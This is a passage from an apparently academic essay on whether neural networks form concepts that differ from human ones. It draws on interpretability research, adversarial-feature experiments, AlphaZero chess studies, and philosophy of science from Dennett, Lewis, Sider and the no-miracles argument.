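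To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. It broke a feature for Einstein down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that simply making dictionaries larger is unlikely to yield a canonical set, and they were unsure whether one exists.

The two dictionaries of shapes don't necessarily disagree about the network. If the pattern for "blue square" is the sum of those for "blue" and "square", changing "red square" to "blue square" alters the network's activity in the same way as changing "red" to "blue", so the choice between six features and nine is partly one of notation. Real features don't always combine this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a feature for words starting with S that may fail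 to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for "short" responds instead. Someone who used the general feature to detect words starting with S would miss some of them.

### What to do about multiple explanations

One response is to accept any explanation that predicts a network's behavior and lets us control it. Paulo and Belrose take this view of features, calling them a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present their features as one valid approximation among others.

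This works well if the purpose is clear. An engineer who wants to stop a model from mentioning Einstein can use any feature that does so without side effects. It works less well for predicting what a network will do in new conditions, because explanations that agree on every tested case may disagree on others. In the XOR circuit, for example, the gates "not both, or neither" and "not both" agree on all four inputs. But they would give different results if we forced the incoming values to 0 for "not both" and 1 for "neither", a combination that never occurs normally.

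Stricter criteria could rule out some explanations. One option is to prefer the smallest circuit, and sometimes this leaves only one explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* found that in several versions of GPT-2, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of the model's 144 attention heads was enough to carry the variable for a task. But in the XOR networks, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

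They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the proposed circuit. A circuit that computes XOR by itself would then be only a candidate until we checked whether the rest of the network affects the answer when the whole network runs. Barez and colleagues recommend similar tests of whether removing a feature removes the behavior, whether activating it alone produces the behavior, and whether it affects anything else. Such tests should eliminate many weak explanations, but more than one explanation may remain.

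A third approach is to constrain the network during training so that it has fewer valid descriptions. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activity (1, 1) could be the first two features together or the third alone. If we allow only perpendicular directions, we have to leave out (1, 1), and the description is unique. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the features toward perpendicular directions, and that this made the features easier to identify reliably.

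In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build concepts into a model from the start. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label the training text for Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Just before the model outputs a word, a module expresses the model's internal state in terms of these concepts, plus a part for information they don't cover. Each possible word's score is a sum of separate contributions, so we can calculate exactly how much each concept added, and increase or reduce it.

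In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that this module slightly reduced performance, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. They also report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developers' own results, and other groups would need to confirm them.

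The last step of Steerling-8B's calculation has a definite explanation, but the earlier layers still have to determine which concepts apply, and they could have several valid explanations, as in any other network. The developers also chose the named concepts before training. The model may therefore be easier to monitor and control than an ordinary one, but it is less suitable for discovering which concepts a network would form on its own.

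## Machine concepts that differ from human ones

Suppose that a network sorts photographs of animals as accurately as a biologist does, but nothing inside it corresponds to tails, ears or any other feature the biologist would mention. Someone might conclude that the network has found a way of dividing up animals that is different from ours and just as good. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

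1. Both schemes of concepts fit the evidence equally well.
2. They are not the same scheme in different notation.
3. No further evidence favors one over the other, and neither does any virtue such as simplicity.
4. The world itself does not privilege one way of dividing it up.
5. Therefore, the two schemes are equally valid.

The argument would fail without premise 4, because the first three premises show only that we don't know which scheme is better. For example, perhaps nobody can ever learn whether space closes on itself, but it either does or doesn't, so the rival answers can't both be right.

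### Whether the two schemes are tied

Researchers usually measure fit by accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data, but this accuracy is not enough to establish premise 1. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT models that scored nearly the same on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

Fit also depends on the task. Biologists who study ancestry group the blue whale with the hippopotamus. An ecologist might group it with the whale shark instead, because both filter small animals out of seawater. The first grouping is better for predicting how a blue whale feeds its young, and the second for predicting what happens to it when those small animals become scarce. Neither scientist has to show that the two groupings fit equally well, because they use them for different purposes. A network trained only to label photographs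 has never had to make either prediction, so if it labels them as the biologist does, it matches her on only a small part of what she uses her concepts for.

Premise 2 requires comparing whole schemes. For example, the variables that Chen and colleagues extracted from video may together carry the same information as the familiar ones, even though they don't all match familiar variables individually. The premise also requires knowing what the machine's scheme is. A single network can have several valid interpretations, so our concepts may differ from those in one interpretation but not another.

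Premise 3 covers every test that anyone could run, so it is hard to establish. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, one with 91% accuracy and the other with 89%, and they disagree about 10% of cases. The better model is right in 60% of those disagreements. Among 1,000 random cases, we should expect about 100 disagreements, with the better model right in about 60 of them, which is about as surprising as 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. If we can pick out the cases on which the models disagree, we need to check only those 100. Two schemes that look tied on a general test may therefore be easy to separate with a few well-chosen cases.

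If the models never disagree, we have to choose between them using virtues such as simplicity. But the "grue" example showed that judgments of simplicity can depend on the language we start with, so it may be unclear whether the schemes are equally simple.

### Whether the world has a preferred division

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view close to premise 4. He held that a pattern in data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A "glider" is a shape made of five "on" cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognizes gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating each cell, although she will go wrong if something hits the glider. Dennett counts gliders as real even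 though the rules mention only cells.

Dennett also thought that two people could find different patterns in the same data and both succeed. Suppose a picture consists of 1,000 black or white dots. Jones and Brown each have a simple pattern that gets 900 dots right, but their patterns differ. Each needs about 470 bits to list the exceptions, compared with 1,000 bits for listing every dot, so both patterns are real by Dennett's standard. Jones and Brown disagree about which dots are noise, and Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact that settles it. He was mainly interested in beliefs and desires, where two observers might explain a person's behavior by different beliefs and predict it equally well.

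However, the process that produced the data may favor one pattern. Suppose that a printer made the picture by printing Jones's pattern and changing each dot with a probability of 10%, and that the two patterns differ on 200 dots. Brown's pattern then matched the first picture by a remarkable coincidence. In the next picture, Jones should be right about 900 dots again, but Brown about only

0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 200 = 740

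This is the most serious problem for anyone who infers from Dennett's examples that two successful schemes are equally valid. A defender can reply that the two patterns may stay tied however many pictures we look at. Even if they do, someone who knew both patterns might do better than either Jones or Brown. If Jones and Brown never make the same mistake, she can be certain of every dot on which they agree, and she needs only about 200 bits to record who is right about the rest. Both of their descriptions would then be incomplete.

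David Lewis took a very different view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he argued that only a small minority of properties make things genuinely similar. A sparrow, a robin, a teapot and a stone can form 16 collections, counting the empty one, and we could treat membership in each collection as a property. Any two of the four things then share exactly four of these properties, so by this count the sparrow is no more like the robin than like the teapot. Lewis called the properties that do make things similar *natural*. The most natural ones are those that physicists try to discover, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the more directly we can define them in terms of these.

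Lewis also needed natural properties to make sense of simplicity. We can make any complicated theory T look simple by defining a word F that applies to everything if T is true and to nothing if T is false. "Everything is F" is then a three-word theory that is true in exactly the same circumstances as T. To rule this out, Lewis required that we state theories in words for natural properties before comparing their simplicity.

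Theodore Sider developed the idea further in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a world full of fluid, red on one side of a boundary and blue on the other. The inhabitants ignore this boundary and draw a diagonal one across it, calling everything on one side of their line "bred" and everything on the other "rue". They apply these words correctly, so what they say is true. Yet Sider thinks they have missed something, because their words group some of the red fluid with some of the blue. In his view, good inquiry requires both true beliefs and concepts that match the world's structure, so one of two accurate schemes can be better than the other. He applies this to words such as "exists" too, which is why he and Putnam disagree about counting objects.

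The hardest question for Lewis and Sider is how anyone could find out which concepts match the world's structure. Sider answers that we should trust the concepts in our best theories. But we choose the best theory partly for its simplicity, and Lewis needed natural properties to explain what simplicity is. If premise 3 is true, a machine's scheme ties with ours on both evidence and virtues, so this method can't identify the better one. Sider could still say that one of them is worse, and could fairly add that a fact may exist even if nobody can discover it, as with the topology of space.

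The two sides are closer on the concepts that people and machines use. On Lewis's account, "dog" and "exposed king" are far from the most natural properties, and naturalness comes in degrees, so two schemes for classifying animals might be equally natural. Dennett accepted that some patterns are much more useful for prediction than others. Both could therefore agree that two such schemes are equally good, or that one is better. For most machine concepts, the argument depends more on whether the first three premises are true than on whether the world has a preferred division at the most basic level.

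### Five explanations of a difference

When a machine's concepts differ from ours, they may be an equally good alternative, but there are other possible explanations. The machine may instead rely on an *artifact*, a regularity that comes from how people collected the data or trained the model, such as the ink marks around skin lesions. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning is never free of theory, because researchers make assumptions when they frame a problem, collect data, and design, train and evaluate a model. Researchers who ignore these assumptions may mistake a statistical artifact for structure in the world, or an arbitrary modeling choice for a discovery.

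The machine's concepts may also be ours in different notation, an improvement on ours, or incommensurable with ours. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation. It is an original synthesis of the arguments and experiments discussed so far, not an established set of tests.

| Explanation | Accuracy on a shared task | Under distribution shift | When we retrain | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
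| Artifact | Equal or higher on familiar data | Often falls sharply | Returns if it comes from the data, may vanish if it comes from the random seed | Into an irrelevant cue, or into nothing stable |
| Notational variant | Equal | Equal on every input | May look different each time | Complete in both directions |
| Alternative carving | About equal | About equal overall, with different strengths | Returns, at least with similar designs and tasks | Partial, or in one direction |
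| Advance | Higher | Remains higher | Returns in other strong models | Machine's concepts recover our successful distinctions, but not the reverse |
| Incommensurability | Could be equal, higher or lower | No particular result | Should return | Incomplete in both directions, even for someone who understands both |

No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart. An artifact in the data will return every time we retrain on those data, so a feature that many networks learn may not be useful on other data. To find out, we would need to collect data in another way and check whether the feature still predicts well. The same network may also need more than one explanation, since some of its features could be artifacts and others improvements.

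A conceptual advance is easiest to recognize when translation works in only one direction. A network that stores x and y can compute x² and y², but one that stores only the squares can't recover the signs of x and y. If the signs matter for new problems, the first network will do better on them. One-way translation is not enough to show an advance, however, because the extra information could be useless. A network that stores the exact color of every pixel can recover much more than we can, but its concepts needn't be better than ours.

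A failed translation doesn't show that two schemes are incommensurable. The researchers may have had too little data, looked only for linear relationships, or compared concepts one at a time instead of in whole sets. The theorem about natural latents guarantees that a translation exists in certain cases, but not that anyone can find it. Kuhn also distinguished translating a scheme from learning it. A historian can learn to think in terms of an abandoned theory, much as a child learns a first language, even if some of its terms have no equivalent in modern science. To show incommensurability, we would need someone who has learned both schemes to explain which claims she can't express in each, and why adding new words doesn't help.

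### Image features that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers rely on real patterns that people can't see. Adversarial examples are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. The paper proposes that the alterations change features that really do help predict the correct label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

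They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that the label y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The feature is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

is clearly positive, so that it tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. It is *robust* if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

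average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)

A feature that passes the first test but not the second is useful but non-robust.

A simple calculation shows how a feature can predict almost perfectly and still be fragile. Suppose that a picture has 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each is 0.05y plus independent noise with a variance of 1. One pixel tells us almost nothing, since its sign matches the label only about 52% of the time. But if we add up all the pixels, we get 500y plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum is now wrong less than once in a million pictures. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the wrong direction, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, the sum becomes

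500y − 1,000y = −500y

and the sign is nearly always wrong. On the scale that Ilyas and colleagues use, the feature's usefulness goes from 0.98 to −0.98.

To show that actual datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary pictures and chose a new label for each. They then changed each picture very slightly until a standard network gave it the new label. A picture now labeled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on the changed pictures and their new labels, then tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. The new network classified these well, although its training set looked completely mislabeled to people. It must have learned from the tiny changes, because in one version of the experiment the new labels were random, so the visible animal did not predict them.

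A second version, even less favorable to the network, gave every class a fixed new label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. A network could learn to label anything that looks like a dog as a cat, which would make it fail on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the result to show that networks can learn non-robust features even when the visible features point to a different class.

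Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last hidden layer as the training picture did. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was accurate and also fairly resistant to adversarial changes. When they started with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the starting network, so they were not merely due to quirks of one network's weights.

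These experiments count against explaining every non-robust feature as an accident of training. The features predict the labels of new pictures, and networks with different designs can learn them. Ilyas and colleagues also use them to explain why changes that fool one network often fool others. But we can't yet conclude that the networks' way of classifying animals is as good as ours. After an adversary changes the picture of the dog, it still shows a dog. A person classifies it correctly and the network doesn't, so the two schemes are not equally accurate once we include altered pictures. If the task is to identify the animal, premise 3 is false.

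People may miss these features because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because we can't take in fine patterns that extend over a whole image. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether we would use them in our own categories if we could see them. He thinks the answer requires a theory of artifacts. An artifact can be informative. For example, the siren of an approaching ambulance sounds higher than it would if the ambulance were parked. The rise in pitch is not a property of the siren, but someone who understands its cause can use it to calculate the ambulance's speed. Similarly, a faint pattern in a photograph might come from the interaction between a dog's fur and the camera. It would be a poor guide to what dogs are, but useful for labeling photographs taken with that camera.

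*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a later paper, distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some are small patterns that look meaningless but occur together with recognizable features. A fragment of fur texture, for example, might look like noise by itself but still help make a picture look like a dog, and we could partly translate such a pattern into familiar terms. Other non-robust features are artifacts of the dataset and have no such connection. The paper concludes that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than adversarial changes make them seem.

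Some adversarial changes do not use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention a 2019 construction that produces such changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these examples "adversarial bugs", and they seem to be blind spots of a particular set of weights. They are more likely to be training artifacts, and retraining may remove them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original interpretation more broadly. Ilyas and colleagues extracted their features from networks trained on labeled pictures, then tested them on more networks of the same type. A more demanding test would check whether networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures, can use the same features. If they can't, the features are probably shortcuts specific to one training method rather than properties that any capable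 learner would find.

The original experiments are therefore strong evidence that networks can use predictive patterns that people don't notice, but weak evidence that these patterns amount to an alternative way of classifying animals. Fine texture, camera artifacts and blind spots in the weights need different explanations, and a researcher has to test each feature separately.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

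Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts that improve on ours, because the best programs play better than any person. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from activity in the trained network. Many of these concepts became predictable during the same period of training in which AlphaZero was rapidly learning how to open a game. Its concepts therefore overlap with ours, at least in large part.

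Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the part that doesn't overlap. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, and represent it as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's internal activity. To find such directions, they used the program's search, which compares possible sequences of moves. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at some point in the sequence that AlphaZero prefers, and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse sequence. They looked for a direction that satisfies

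v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point compared, and that involves as few units as possible. If AlphaZero prefers a plan because it makes the pieces more active, for instance, the direction should track how active the pieces are.

Two filters then narrowed the candidate concepts from AlphaZero. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another network with no knowledge of it played similar positions better after seeing examples. It also had to be novel, meaning that positions from AlphaZero's games contained information about it that positions from human games lacked. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

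Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe a position in which White's queen and rook are aiming at an exposed black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found the concept hard to name without oversimplifying, but describe it roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board.

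Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions like this. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to other examples of the same concepts and attempted a new set. The share of positions where they chose AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Each worked through 36 to 48 positions in total, so if these were split equally between the first test, the study stage and the second test, the four improved by about five, three, two and one positions.

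The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen positions in which the obvious attack was wrong might simply start to avoid obvious attacks. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable substitute for playing strength because AlphaZero is so strong, but they don't show that the grandmasters went on to win more games. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

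Despite these limits, the results are better explained as an advance on human concepts than as an equally good alternative or a case of incommensurability. AlphaZero's plans are better than the ones people would normally choose, which contradicts premise 1. The grandmasters could understand the plans after seeing a few examples, and their comments showed that they appreciated the ideas. According to Schut and colleagues, the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against traditional principles. People may have learned that an idea matters only in certain positions, while AlphaZero had no such habits. If so, people and AlphaZero differ partly in when they use a concept rather than in which concepts they have.

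The study was bound to find teachable concepts, because its first filter kept only those that another network could learn from examples. This limits how far we can generalize. The 97.6% that the filter rejected may be noise, combinations of several concepts, or something too intricate to teach this way. Schut and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's games produced more varied internal activity than grandmasters' games in two late layers of the network, which is some evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that people lack. However, they measured the human games with AlphaZero's own network, which may be less sensitive to distinctions that only people make. We also don't know whether the same concepts would reappear if someone trained AlphaZero again.

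*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a different chess program, a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the center, from the network's internal activity. Their best method was about 80–85% accurate for well-defined concepts in early layers, but typically only 50–65% accurate in the fifteenth of the 18 layers. They conclude that the network's processing becomes increasingly alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

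The measurements have other possible explanations. The last layers have to produce a move, and they may discard information about the center once earlier layers have used it. Or they may keep the information in a form that simple detection methods can't read. Similarly, a person who has decided to move a knight might stop thinking about why, and we wouldn't infer that her concepts had become alien.

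Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that memorized openings are useless. They fitted their detectors to ordinary chess positions and applied them to Chess960 positions. They report a 10–20% drop in accuracy in the text, but their individual results show drops of only about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The detectors still worked to some extent, but the network's play suffered more, falling from grandmaster strength to closer to amateur level. This suggests that much of its skill depended on familiar positions. If its unfamiliar concepts were generally better than ours, we would expect them to help more when the starting position changes.

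Chess also shows why premise 4 needs care. The rules determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, so two conflicting evaluations of a position can't both be correct. But the rules don't contain concepts such as "control of the center". People introduced these because nobody can calculate every continuation. Different concepts might work best for players with different memories and habits, even though they play by the same rules.

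### Whether success shows that a model's concepts are true

According to the *no-miracles argument* for scientific realism, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Darrell Rowbottom and his co-authors have applied this argument to AI. In their first version, they argued that a system such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably contains accurate representations of what it predicts. They claimed only that the no-miracles argument is about as good for AI systems as for scientific theories, not that it is sound.

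Since a network doesn't contain a theory written in sentences, their argument concerns accuracy rather than truth:

1. A system that accurately represents its subject is likely to succeed.
2. A system that does not is unlikely to succeed.
3. Therefore, a successful system probably represents its subject accurately.

Rowbottom and his co-authors argue that selection explains why we have a successful system, but not what makes it succeed. Similarly, a player wins a tournament by beating everyone else, but we can still ask what makes her so good. Their argument answers the objection that training explains a network's success, because it keeps only the changes that improve the network's predictions. Van Fraassen made a point similar to this objection about science, where unsuccessful theories don't survive.

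The more serious difficulty is that the conclusion depends on how common accurate systems are. Suppose that 90% of accurate systems succeed and 10% of inaccurate ones do. If only 10 of 1,000 systems are accurate, 9 accurate and 99 inaccurate systems will succeed, so a successful system has only about an 8% chance of being accurate. If 200 are accurate, 180 accurate and 80 inaccurate systems will succeed, and the chance is about 69%.

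We can estimate how common accurate systems are from how often systems succeed. In the second example, 260 of the 1,000 succeed, and with the same two percentages this implies that

(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.2

of them are accurate. Rowbottom and his co-authors therefore apply the argument to a whole group of AI systems rather than to one system in isolation. But we have to know the percentages first, and someone who doubts the link between success and accuracy will not grant that only 10% of inaccurate systems succeed. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, concludes that the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories have been. For AI, this suggests looking at particular kinds of system rather than making a general claim.

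The Rashomon effect makes the second premise less reassuring than it seems. A trillion successful decision trees can be only about a billionth of their class. If each gives a different, incompatible account of the subject, at most one of them is right. Nearly all the successful trees are then inaccurate, even though an inaccurate tree is extremely unlikely to succeed.

This example is extreme, because many trees in a Rashomon set make the same predictions or express the same rule in different ways. But even with ten models instead of a trillion, success alone wouldn't justify believing everything a model implies. If all ten are equally successful but each identifies a different variable as the cause of an outcome, and we have no reason to favor any of them, each has at most a 10% chance of being right.

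A defender can argue only for what all the successful models share. In the fertilizer example, they share the combined effect of the two fertilizers but not its division between them. This is a version of selective realism, but a researcher can train or list many models now and compare them, while historians have to wait for a new theory to see which parts of the old one last. She still has to test the shared part under new conditions, since all the models may rely on the same artifact.

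It is also unclear what it means for a network to represent something. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes a current debate over whether deep networks represent their targets in the sense that matters to science, that is, whether we can justifiably draw conclusions about the target from the model. A network might predict rain accurately even if we don't know what we could learn about the atmosphere from any quantity inside it.

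*Explaining AI's successes* (2026), a later paper from Rowbottom's research project, therefore makes a weaker claim. It argues that predictive success is evidence of hidden *quasi-representations*, which would count as representations if they were about something. For example, something inside GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting, might correspond to features of the weather in a way that explains the system's accurate forecasts, even if it is not about the weather in the way that a meteorologist's thoughts are. The paper presents the new argument as more plausible because it claims less, and as acceptable to both selective realists and anti-realists. Because it claims less, the argument also gives little support to the claim that a network's concepts divide the world correctly.

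Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that follows real regularities, is stably connected to the target, and supports reliable predictions. He thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the scientific ideal of understanding, because their internal symbols aren't aligned with the target, they don't explicitly explain it in terms of more basic things, and they do little to unify different phenomena. On this account, a network can get the regularities right without having the concepts that would best explain them. This fits the image classifiers well, since they can use a faint pattern to predict that a picture shows a dog without representing anything that makes the animal a dog.
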